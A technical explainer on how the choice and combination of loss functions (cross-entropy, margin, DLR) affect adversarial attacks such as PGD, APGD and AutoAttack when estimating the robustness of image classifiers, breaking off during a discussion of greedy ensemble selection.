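# Choosing, combining and searching for loss functions in adversarial attacks on image classifiers

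## What has to be measured, and why the attack's loss matters

An image classifier is a function, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each possible class. The class with the highest logit is the classifier's answer. An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, although a person would still see the same object. To measure how well a classifier resists such changes, an evaluator runs an algorithm that adjusts the pixels of each test image in search of a mistake, then counts the images for which the algorithm finds none.

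The attack algorithm changes an image step by step to increase a loss function, which rises as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. Several loss functions are in common use, and on the same classifier they can give quite different counts of successful attacks. An evaluator who picks a poor one will report a classifier as more robust than it is.

### Robust accuracy

The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, defines "slightly" as the largest change that the attack may make, measured in a stated norm. Most of the literature uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which limits the change to each colour value of each pixel separately. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The $\ell_2$ norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change instead, so a large change to a few pixels can use as much of the budget as a small change to many.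 Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the set of allowed changes part of the problem's definition. Since then, a claim of robustness has applied only to one such set and has not covered changes outside it, such as a rotation or a shift in colour.

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation, so an image it gets wrong before any attack also counts against it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing this share exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so researchers estimate it with attacks. A successful perturbation proves that the classifier can be fooled on that image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it can't be, since a better attack might have succeeded. Every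 attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

So if two attacks respect the same budget on the same model and test images, the one that reports the lower robust accuracy is closer to the true value, even if the true value is unknown. It is harder to tell how close. Certification methods prove lower bounds on robust accuracy, but according to Croce and colleagues these are often far too low, especially for models that were not trained with certification in mind. For models that were, the proven lower bound and the upper bound from attacks can nearly meet. One model on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and the best attack listed reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, but the model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

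Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. Defences are models, training methods or added components meant to resist adversarial examples. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench is the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness.

### Three risks and two gaps

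The attacker wants to maximise the 0-1 loss, which is 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right. This loss is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the boundary between classes, so its gradient gives no information about the direction of the boundary. The attacker instead maximises a differentiable surrogate loss, in the hope that the classifier will misclassify the resulting image.

Xia, Li and Li (2021), in *Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search*, set out what this substitution costs, as groundwork for AutoLoss-AR, their program for finding new loss formulas. They distinguish three risks. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an image with true class $y$, and $B(x,\epsilon)$ the set of images within the budget. The true risk is

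$$R = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} \ell_{0\text{-}1}(f(x'), y)\Big],$$

the share of images for which some allowed perturbation causes a mistake. Robust accuracy is $1 - R$. Now let the attacker maximise a surrogate $\ell_s$ instead, and suppose that the maximisation is perfect:

$$R' = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{0\text{-}1}(f(x'), y)\big], \qquad x' = \operatorname*{argmax}_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} \ell_s(f(x'), y).$$

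The surrogate chooses the image and the 0-1 loss does the scoring. For a deep network nobody can find that exact maximum, so a real evaluation uses some algorithm $m$ that gets part of the way:

$$R'' = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{0\text{-}1}(f(x'), y)\big], \qquad x' = m(f, x, y, B, \epsilon, \ell_s).$$

The published figure is $1 - R''$. Its error, $R - R''$, is never negative and has two parts. The surrogate gap, $R - R'$, is the mistakes that even a perfect maximiser of the surrogate loss would miss. The optimisation gap, $R' - R''$, is the effect of imperfect search. The choice of loss affects both gaps because it determines where the maximum is and how hard it is to reach.

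The optimisation gap can be negative. If the exact maximum of the surrogate is an image that the classifier still gets right, an algorithm that stops before reaching it may stop on an image that the classifier gets wrong. A higher surrogate loss therefore doesn't prove that an attack is better, and evaluators compare attacks by the misclassifications they find.

### How the attack climbs

The standard algorithm is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Despite the name, the attack goes uphill. Mądry and colleagues start it from a random point within the budget and repeat one step:

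$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big).$$

First the algorithm runs the current image through the network, computes the loss $L$ and backpropagates to get the gradient, which gives the direction that would raise the loss for each pixel value. This is one gradient evaluation, the usual unit for measuring how much computation an attack uses. The sign function then keeps only the direction of each entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same step size $\alpha$, except that a value whose gradient is exactly zero stays where it is. Finally the projection $\Pi$ pulls back any value that has left the budget or the valid pixel range. With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255, a pixel value that began at 100 can climb to 102 and then 104, but never past 108. For $\ell_2$ budgets, the step usually follows the gradient scaled to a fixed length instead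 of its sign.

The attack's result depends on $\alpha$, which somebody has to choose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed that choice with Auto-PGD, or APGD. It starts with a step size of twice the budget to explore the allowed region, then reduces it to refine the search. It checks its progress at fixed checkpoints, which in a run of 100 iterations are iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, the search resumes from the best point found so far. Each update also adds a quarter of the previous move as momentum.

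Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models built to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. On most of the other 11, a fixed step of twice the perturbation budget worked best, probably because the gradients of these models are so uninformative that taking large jumps works better than following them closely.

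### Four losses

Write $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$, $z_y$ for the logit of the true class, and $z_{\pi_1} \ge z_{\pi_2} \ge z_{\pi_3} \ge \dots$ for the same logits in descending order. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Cross-entropy (CE), the loss that most classifiers minimise in training, is

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

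To maximise it is to drive down the probability of the true class, wherever that probability goes instead. The margin loss looks only at the true class and its strongest rival:

$$\mathrm{margin} = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y.$$

It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Papers usually label it CW, after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who compared seven attack objectives in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), among them a targeted version of this one. Croce and Hein divided the margin by another difference of logits to get the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

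$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

These three serve untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong answer. A targeted attack pushes towards one chosen wrong class $t$, and for it Croce and Hein give

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - \bar{z}},$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average of the third and fourth largest logits. The changed denominator keeps the loss from becoming constant, which could otherwise happen when the target is itself the third-ranked class.

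Because of the surrogate gap, CE can fail even with a perfect search. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives a construction that shows this. In a version with ten classes, perturbation A lowers the true class to a probability of 0.11, with 0.09 for one rival and 0.10 for each of the other eight. Perturbation B leaves the true class at 0.49 and puts 0.51 on a single rival. Only B is an adversarial example, but CE is 2.21 at A and 0.71 at B, so an attacker who maximises CE exactly will choose A and report the image as robust. A real network may not produce both outputs within one image's perturbation budget, but the example shows that maximising CE is not guaranteed to find an adversarial example when one exists.

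Maximising the margin does come with a guarantee. Robey and colleagues prove that if the largest margin over all rivals and all allowed perturbations is positive, the perturbation that attains it is an adversarial example, and that otherwise none exists, so the surrogate gap is zero. The same reasoning covers DLR, which is also positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, except in the case of ties.

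If perfect search were available, everyone would use the margin. The optimisation gap complicates the choice. For example, a classifier with four classes might give an image the logits 14, 2, −1 and −3, where the first class is the true one. Multiplying every logit by 10 produces a second classifier that gives the same answer on every image, so its robust accuracy is also the same.

| Quantity | Logits 14, 2, −1, −3 | Logits 140, 20, −10, −30 |
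|---|---|---|
| Probability of the strongest rival | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵³, stored as 0 |
| CE | 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| Margin | −12 | −120 |
| DLR | −12/15 = −0.8 | −120/150 = −0.8 |
| Targeted DLR, second class as target | −12/16 = −0.75 | −120/160 = −0.75 |

The trouble with CE lies in its gradient,

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \nabla_x z_i.$$

When $p_y$ is nearly 1, every coefficient in the cross-entropy gradient is nearly 0. This does little harm for the first classifier, because PGD uses only the signs of the gradient. For the second, the coefficients are smaller than the smallest positive number in single precision, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so they are rounded to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD leaves the image unchanged and the attack is recorded as a failure. Yu and Xu, in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point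 Errors*, find that this happens once the gap between the two largest logits reaches about 103 in single precision, about 17 in half precision and about 744 in double. DLR has the same value and the same gradient for both classifiers. The margin is ten times larger for the second classifier, but its gradient has the same signs, so PGD takes the same steps on both.

One real model like the second classifier is a 2019 defence by Matan Atzmon and colleagues, whose two largest logits can differ by thousands. It correctly classifies 81.30% of unaltered test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. In Croce and Hein's tests, with a budget of 0.031, APGD with CE reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, while APGD with targeted DLR reduced it to 41.16%. They also ran plain PGD with CE on the same model after dividing its logits by 10, 100 and 1,000.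 At the original scale almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and dividing the logits was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

Vanishing gradients don't fully explain why CE overestimates robustness. Yu and Xu found that it also did so on TRADES, another well-known defence, where the logit gaps were no more than about 10, far below the threshold. They blame rounding errors in the gradient, and to reduce them they divide the logits by the gap between the top two before computing CE. In the example above, this gives the true class a probability of 0.53 for either classifier. The rescaling helps, but rounding error is a doubtful explanation, because the measured robustness hardly changed when Yu and Xu repeated the PGD attack in double precision, which cuts rounding error by a factor of several hundred million.

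A likelier explanation is that rescaling changes which competing classes influence the attack. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the CE gradient as a weighted sum over the gaps between neighbouring logits in the ranking, with weights that depend on the scale. Nearly all the weight falls on the top two classes when the logits are large, but the other classes also count when the logits are small. In Yu and Xu's experiment on the number of logits, the attack became stronger as more logits contributed to the gradient, which fits this explanation. That is a point in favour of CE, which uses all the logits, whereas the margin loss uses two and DLR uses three.

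### The best loss changes with the model

Xia and colleagues ran the hand-designed losses as baselines on seven RobustBench models, all trained on adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. RobustBench names each model after the first author and year of the defence. Each attack ran for 100 steps with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and robust accuracy was measured on the whole CIFAR-10 test set. On Engstrom2019, PGD left a robust accuracy of 51.85% with CE and 52.40% with the margin loss, so CE was the better loss. On Wang2019, it left 61.81% with CE and 58.30% with the margin loss. An evaluator who chose CE based on the first model would have overstated the second model's robust accuracy by at least 3.5 percentage points.

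The table shows their APGD results on five of the models beside the AutoAttack results listed by RobustBench. All values are robust accuracy in per cent, so a lower value means a stronger attack.

| Model | CE | Margin | DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom2019 | 51.77 | 52.34 | 53.11 | 49.25 |
| Wong2020 | 45.91 | 45.95 | 47.15 | 43.21 |
| Hendrycks2019 | 57.20 | 56.39 | 57.18 | 54.92 |
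| Rice2020 | 56.92 | 55.33 | 56.04 | 53.42 |
| Wang2019 | 61.74 | 58.12 | 58.95 | 56.29 |

Some of these differences are tiny. On Wong2020, CE leads the margin by four images in ten thousand, and with plain PGD the order reverses. CE has a clearer lead on Engstrom2019, where PGD at a budget of 12/255 gives 29.62% with CE and 31.69% with the margin. The budget can also change the order. On Hendrycks2019, the margin is ahead at 8/255, by 56.54% to 57.25% under PGD, but CE is ahead at 12/255, by 36.52% to 37.05%.

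Engstrom2019 also shows that the optimisation gap alone can make an attack miss adversarial examples. A perfect maximiser of the margin would find an adversarial example wherever one exists, but PGD with the margin left accuracy at 52.40% on a model whose robust accuracy is at most 49.25%. PGD's failure to maximise the margin accounts for the whole difference of at least 3.15 points.

Across a wider set of 43 models, Croce and Hein found that APGD was strongest on average with DLR, which left a robust accuracy of 48.53%, compared with 49.46% for the margin loss and 54.00% for CE. The margin loss was worse than DLR by as much as 21 points on one model and never better by more than 5. But they also tested six randomised models, whose answer to the same image can vary between runs, three of them at two budgets each. In all nine tests, untargeted APGD did better with CE than with DLR. Their explanation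 is that maximising CE keeps lowering the model's confidence in the true class, which helps because an image that is only just misclassified on one run may be classified correctly on the next.

These results also limit an early and influential conjecture by Mądry and colleagues that a model robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that relies on gradients. Their evidence was that the final loss values were nearly the same when they restarted PGD with CE 100,000 times on each of a handful of images. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 model, which has 44.75% accuracy under APGD with CE and 44.04% under AutoAttack. But for a later defence, adversarial interpolation training, accuracy drops from 71.40% under APGD with CE to 36.45% under AutoAttack. Consistent loss values suggest that PGD maximizes CE about as well as any other method does, but they don't show whether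 the inputs with the highest CE are the ones the model misclassifies.

Results on newer models look more uniform. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) compared APGD using CE with APGD using untargeted DLR on eight models, and DLR gave the stronger attack on all eight. Its lead ranged from 0.4 points on a CIFAR-10 model under an $\ell_2$ budget to 4.9 on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. All eight models come from a single training recipe, so the results are weak evidence about defences built differently.

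Even an evaluator who knew in advance which of the three losses was best for each model would have overstated the model's robustness. On the five models in the table, the robust accuracy under the best loss is between 1.5 and 2.7 points above AutoAttack's figure, which is itself only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

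## Running several losses and keeping the worst result for each image

An evaluator who doesn't know which loss suits a model can run several attacks with different losses and combine the results, usually in an attack ensemble. Each attack runs separately on the same image, and the image counts as broken if any of them finds an adversarial example. This follows from the definition of robust accuracy, since one successful perturbation shows that an image isn't robust.

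Suppose that a model classifies ten images correctly and an evaluator runs three attacks on them.

| Attack | Images broken | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| C | 1, 2, 7 | 70% |
| Ensemble of A, B and C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 30% |

The lowest of the three separate figures, 60%, is the result for the single attack that does best across the whole test set, but a real attacker can use a different attack on each image. If the 60% comes from attack A, reporting it would count images 5, 6 and 7 as robust, although B and C have already produced adversarial examples for them.

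In symbols, let $s_a(i)$ be 1 if image $i$ survives attack $a$ and 0 if it doesn't. Then for $n$ images

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \min_a s_a(i) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} s_a(i).$$

The left side is the ensemble's robust accuracy, and the right side is the lowest robust accuracy under any single attack. They are equal only when one attack breaks every image that any of the others breaks. Both are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, so the left side is always at least as close to it.

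An attack's own score is a poor guide to what it adds to an ensemble. C is the weakest of the three attacks, but without it the ensemble's figure would be 40%. A fourth attack that broke images 1 to 5 would have the best individual score, 50%, but would add nothing. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) proves that adding an attack never lowers an ensemble's success rate, and that the gain from adding a given attack never increases as the ensemble grows. For instance, B breaks four images by itself, but only two that A misses.

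### AutoAttack, step by step

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as an ensemble with no settings for the user to tune. Its four attacks run in a fixed order.

| Attack | What it searches for | Runs per image | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | A higher cross-entropy | 1 | 100 iterations |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | A higher targeted DLR loss | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations |
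| Targeted FAB | The smallest change that crosses a class boundary | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations |
| Square Attack | A better loss value, by random trial | 1 | 5,000 queries |

The first attack runs APGD once with CE. The second runs APGD nine times with the targeted DLR loss, once towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image. This covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but leaves out 990 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

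The third attack is FAB, short for fast adaptive boundary, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, rather than maximising a loss within a budget. The evaluator counts a success if that perturbation fits the budget. At each iteration, FAB uses the gradients of the logits to approximate the boundary between two classes as flat, and projects the image onto that approximation. It also pulls the result back towards the original image to keep the perturbation small. The untargeted version considers the boundary with every wrong class at each iteration, so its memory and computing needs grow with the number of classes. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted version, which considers one boundary at a time.

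Square Attack comes last. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help, judging them only by the model's scores. A query is one forward pass to get those scores.

Each attack starts from the original image or a random point near it, never from the output of an earlier attack. But only the images that have survived every attack so far go on to the next one, as Melis, Scionis and colleagues explain in *Less is More?*. One successful attack is enough to count an image as broken, so skipping broken images saves computation without changing the final count. In the ten-image example, A would run on ten images, B on the six that A left and C on the four that remained, which makes 20 runs instead of 30. Changing the order of the attacks would change the amount of computation but, apart from random variation, not the result.

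Robust models take the most computation to evaluate because more of their images survive to the end, and each of those images goes through 1,000 iterations of APGD, 900 of FAB and 5,000 queries of Square Attack.

Croce and Hein made the second and third attacks targeted after comparing targeted and untargeted versions. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, APGD with targeted DLR gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted version on 35 of 36 models. Targeted FAB gave a lower robust accuracy than untargeted FAB on 29 of 32 CIFAR-10 models. The comparison somewhat favoured the targeted attacks, which had nine runs per image while the untargeted ones had five, but the extra runs are unlikely to explain the widest gaps. On a 2020 defence by Kim and Wang, robust accuracy was 48.41% under untargeted APGD-DLR and 35.93% under the targeted version. Croce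 and Hein left CE untargeted, partly because that version did best against randomised defences.

The results for the separate attacks show how badly each can fail. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under $\ell_\infty$ budgets for six of the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein re-evaluated. The last model classifies MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, and the others classify CIFAR-10.

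| Model | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD-DLR | Targeted FAB | Square | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom2019 | 51.72 | 49.32 | 49.81 | 58.12 | 49.25 |
| Pang and others, 2020, without adversarial training | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Chan and others, 2020 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Wang and Zhang, 2019, the weaker of two models | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
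| Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2020 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Mądry and others, 2018 (MNIST) | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

An evaluator who ran only APGD-CE would have reported 89.48% robust accuracy for a model with no robustness. Targeted APGD-DLR was the most reliable of the four attacks, and the robust accuracy it gave was never more than 12 percentage points above that given by the best attack on the same model.

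Combining successes on different images usually gains little over the best single attack. On 14 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein attacked at 8/255, robust accuracy under the ensemble of four attacks was less than 0.1 points below that under its best member. The largest gap, 2.17 points, was on the Wang and Zhang model. The ensemble's main benefit is that the evaluator doesn't need to know in advance which attack will work.

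### What Square Attack adds

The first three attacks all follow gradients. Some defences make the gradients useless, for example by making them zero or erratic, without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking or gradient obfuscation. All three attacks can therefore overestimate such a model's robustness, whatever losses they use.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) doesn't use gradients. It changes the pixels in a randomly chosen square of the image, runs the model on the result, and keeps the change only if the loss improves. Each change leaves the whole perturbation at roughly the limit of the budget, so the search doesn't use queries on much smaller perturbations. The squares start large and shrink according to a schedule.

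The defence by Xiao, Zhong and Zheng in the table makes the classifier a discontinuous function of the image, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the classifier's behaviour a short distance away. FAB broke none of the images the model had classified correctly, and targeted APGD-DLR left 32.34% of test images correctly classified. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left 20.44%.

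AutoAttack's estimate of 18.50% robust accuracy on the full test set was still far too high. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, robust accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. AutoAttack's standard settings limit Square Attack to 5,000 queries but shrink the squares on a schedule designed for 10,000, so the run stops before it reaches the later, smaller squares.

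Square Attack can also be the best choice on models without such an obvious problem. On all nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested, it left the lowest robust accuracy of the four attacks or tied for the lowest. But it is usually the weakest of the four on CIFAR-10 models trained on adversarial examples. For example, it left Engstrom2019 with 58.12% robust accuracy, almost nine points more than targeted APGD-DLR did.

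### One loss for each wrong class

The second attack in AutoAttack uses an idea from *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019), which introduced an attack called MultiTargeted. MultiTargeted counts any misclassification as a success, but it replaces the margin loss with a separate loss $z_t - z_y$ for each wrong class $t$. It runs PGD on each loss in turn and stops when any run succeeds, so it is an ensemble over target classes.

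The best attainable value is the same either way:

$$\max_{x'} \Big[\max_{t \ne y} z_t(x') - z_y(x')\Big] = \max_{t \ne y} \Big[\max_{x'} \big(z_t(x') - z_y(x')\big)\Big].$$

On the left, a single search follows whichever wrong class is currently strongest, while on the right each class gets its own search. MultiTargeted therefore has no surrogate gap, like the margin, and is meant to reduce the optimisation gap.

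Gowal and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear classifier that has one input value and three classes. Moving the input to the right brings the score of class 1 closer to that of the true class but never above it within the budget, while moving it to the left does raise the score of class 2 above that of the true class. The margin is the larger of two linear functions, so its graph is V-shaped, and PGD climbs whichever side it starts on. A random start falls on the wrong side half the time, so with two restarts the chance of success is $1 - 0.5^2$, or 75%. MultiTargeted does one run for each class and always succeeds.

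They prove that this holds for any classifier that is linear over a convex set of allowed changes. Every difference $z_t - z_y$ is then linear too, so gradient ascent on it can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one, and one run per wrong class is enough. They simulated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. PGD with two restarts found an adversarial example in 96.16% of the cases where one existed, but in only 92.39% of those where just one wrong class was reachable. More robust models leave fewer wrong classes within reach, so ordinary PGD is less reliable against them.

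The guarantee doesn't cover deep networks, because they aren't linear. Gowal and colleagues measured how much the gradients of the logits vary around test images and found that robust CIFAR-10 models were close to linear there, while Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model was not. The attack results follow the same pattern. With 180,000 gradient evaluations per image, MultiTargeted reduced the accuracy of the TRADES model on CIFAR-10 to 53.07%, against 53.70% for ordinary PGD. On the MNIST model, with 1.8 million evaluations per image, PGD did slightly better, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, against 88.43% for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues also searched for the best PGD settings, but used the same MultiTargeted settings throughout. For the MNIST model, many restarts with one loss appear more useful than a choice of losses.

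The number of gradient evaluations MultiTargeted needs per image is the number of steps times the number of restarts per target times the number of targets. On CIFAR-10, 200 steps and 20 restarts for each of nine targets require 36,000 evaluations. The same settings would require almost four million for all 999 wrong classes of ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues therefore allow the attack to target only the wrong classes with the highest logits. On three ImageNet models, two targets were enough to beat PGD with the same number of gradient evaluations. One of these models was a version of another with extra layers to remove noise. It looked more robust than the standard version under PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

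AutoAttack uses far fewer restarts than MultiTargeted. On the TRADES model, it lowered robust accuracy to 53.08%, compared with 53.07% for MultiTargeted, using one APGD run per target instead of 20 much longer PGD runs.

### When each pixel has its own prediction

In semantic segmentation, a model assigns a class to every pixel, and the attacker wants one perturbation that makes as many of these predictions wrong as possible. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, built an ensemble of three losses for this task. Ordinary CE works badly because pixels that are already wrong have the largest gradients, so the attack neglects the rest. The first loss in the ensemble is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, whose gradient fades to zero as a pixel becomes confidently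 wrong. The second is CE on only the pixels that are still classified correctly. The third also leaves out the wrong pixels, but gives more weight to pixels from rare classes. Each loss gets 300 iterations of APGD, which start with twice the allowed budget and gradually reduce it to the real one. For pixel accuracy, the evaluator keeps the most damaging attack for each image rather than for each pixel, because the attacker can submit only one version of the image. The other common measure, mean intersection over union, compares the predicted and true regions of each class across the whole test set, so the worst attack for one image depends on the choices made for all the others. Croce, Singh and Hein therefore search for a good combination by changing one image's attack at a time until no change lowers the score further. On one of their robust models, with a budget of 8/255, the ensemble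 reduced pixel accuracy to 71.7%, compared with 73.9% for the best single loss, and mean intersection over union to 34.6%, compared with 38.4%. The ensemble has no gradient-free attack like Square Attack, so it may overestimate the robustness of models that mask their gradients.

### Redundant attacks and unsuitable ones

An attack that breaks only images already broken by others uses compute without adding information. To measure what each stage of AutoAttack adds, Melis and colleagues ran it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and recorded the share of all 1,000 broken after each stage. The table shows their results at 8/255 for one robust model and one that obfuscates its gradients. A pass is one forward or backward run through the network.

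| Attacks run so far | Robust model: images broken | Passes per image | Obfuscating model: images broken | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% | 142 |
| + targeted APGD-DLR | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% | 629 |
| + targeted FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% | 1,267 |
| + Square | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% | 1,818 |

On the robust model, FAB and Square Attack used 78% of the passes and broke no further images. On two other robust models, they broke at most one more image in a thousand. Melis and colleagues conclude that the two attacks aren't worth the extra computation on robust models. FAB added so little because it always ran after targeted APGD-DLR, which had already broken the images that FAB could have broken. FAB isn't weak by itself, and came within half a point of targeted APGD-DLR on Engstrom2019.

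Leaving attacks out is also risky, because the evaluator has to know beforehand that the model doesn't mask its gradients. Square Attack added nothing on the robust models but almost 11 points on the obfuscating one. Shorter runs can also overestimate robustness. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) dropped FAB as no threat to its models and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40. Its accuracies were about 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench. The paper attributes the difference to borderline images that survive a shorter attack, but dropping FAB may also have contributed, since both settings changed at once.

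Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that running all four AutoAttack attacks at full length does not show how far the result is from the true value. AutoAttack also gives evaluators no way to improve the estimate with more computing time, or to get a rougher one with less.

A fixed list of attacks is also the same for every defence, so all of its attacks can fail for the same reason. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes defences that give the classifier extra "dummy" classes. A standard attack tries to raise any other class's score above the true one's, and a dummy class is the easiest to reach. But the defence doesn't count a dummy class as a real mistake, so the attack stops at a harmless answer and the model looks more robust than it is, even if more attacks with the same goal are added.

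RobustBench deals with part of this problem by restricting entry. Its guidelines, in a copy on the software index Ecosyste.ms, exclude defences that generally have zero gradients, give random outputs, or run an optimisation loop to classify an image. RobustBench also invites outside researchers to submit results from attacks designed for a particular defence, in case developers start to fit their defences to AutoAttack.

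## Choosing the ensemble's attacks and step counts automatically

Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's four attacks and the length of each run by hand, and on robust models most of the computation causes no further images to be misclassified. Liu and colleagues designed AutoAE, a program that automatically chooses which attacks to run from a pool of candidates, and for how many steps, based on their results on a sample of images.

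### The selection rule

AutoAE needs a model to attack, a pool of attacks, a set of labelled images that the model classifies correctly, and a limit on the total number of steps. A step is one iteration of an attack, which Liu and colleagues count as one gradient evaluation. Each entry in the ensemble is an attack with a step count, so APGD for 32 steps and APGD for 160 steps are different entries. The success rate $Q$ is the share of the images that at least one entry causes the model to misclassify.

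AutoAE starts with an empty ensemble $E$. For every possible entry $a$ with $t_a$ steps, it computes the gain per step,

$$\frac{Q(E + a) - Q(E)}{t_a},$$

and adds the entry with the highest value. If several entries tie, it takes the one with the fewest steps. It then recomputes the gains and repeats. It stops when no entry would break a new image, or when the best entry would push the total over the limit.

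Suppose the sample has ten images and the pool has three entries. The last three columns give how many new images each entry would break per step in each round.

| Entry | Images broken | Steps | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0 |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 | chosen |
| C | 1, 2 | 25 | 0.08 | chosen | chosen |

A and C tie in round 1, and AutoAE picks C because it uses fewer steps. C has already broken images 1 and 2, so in round 2 A would add only images 3 and 4. B would add five images, so AutoAE picks B. A then has nothing left to add, and the ensemble breaks seven images in 125 steps. If AutoAE had picked A in round 1, it would have added B next and used 150 steps to break the same seven images.

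The selection itself takes little compute, because an evaluator can run every attack on the sample once, store which images each attack breaks at each step count, and look up the gains in the stored results.

AutoAE finishes by removing any entry whose attack also appears in the ensemble with a longer run. Liu and colleagues say this doesn't weaken the ensemble, but that is certain only if the longer run breaks every image that the shorter one does. APGD sets its checkpoints in proportion to the length of the run, so its 160-step run doesn't begin with the same moves as its 32-step run and could miss an image that the shorter run breaks. The clean-up also keeps any entry that a different attack makes redundant. As a future improvement, Liu and colleagues suggest letting the program delete and swap entries.

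### Diminishing returns and the 63% guarantee

AutoAE always adds the best next entry and never reconsiders a choice, so the final ensemble can be poor. But there is a limit to how poor, because the gain from adding any given attack shrinks or stays the same as the ensemble grows.

To see why, take a single image and an entry $a$. The gain from adding $a$ is 1 if $a$ breaks the image and nothing already in the ensemble does, and 0 otherwise. Adding other entries first can reduce a gain of 1 to 0, if one of them breaks the image. It can't raise a gain of 0 to 1, because either the ensemble already breaks the image or $a$ can't break it. Since adding other entries first never increases the gain on any image, it never increases the average gain either. Functions with this property are called submodular.

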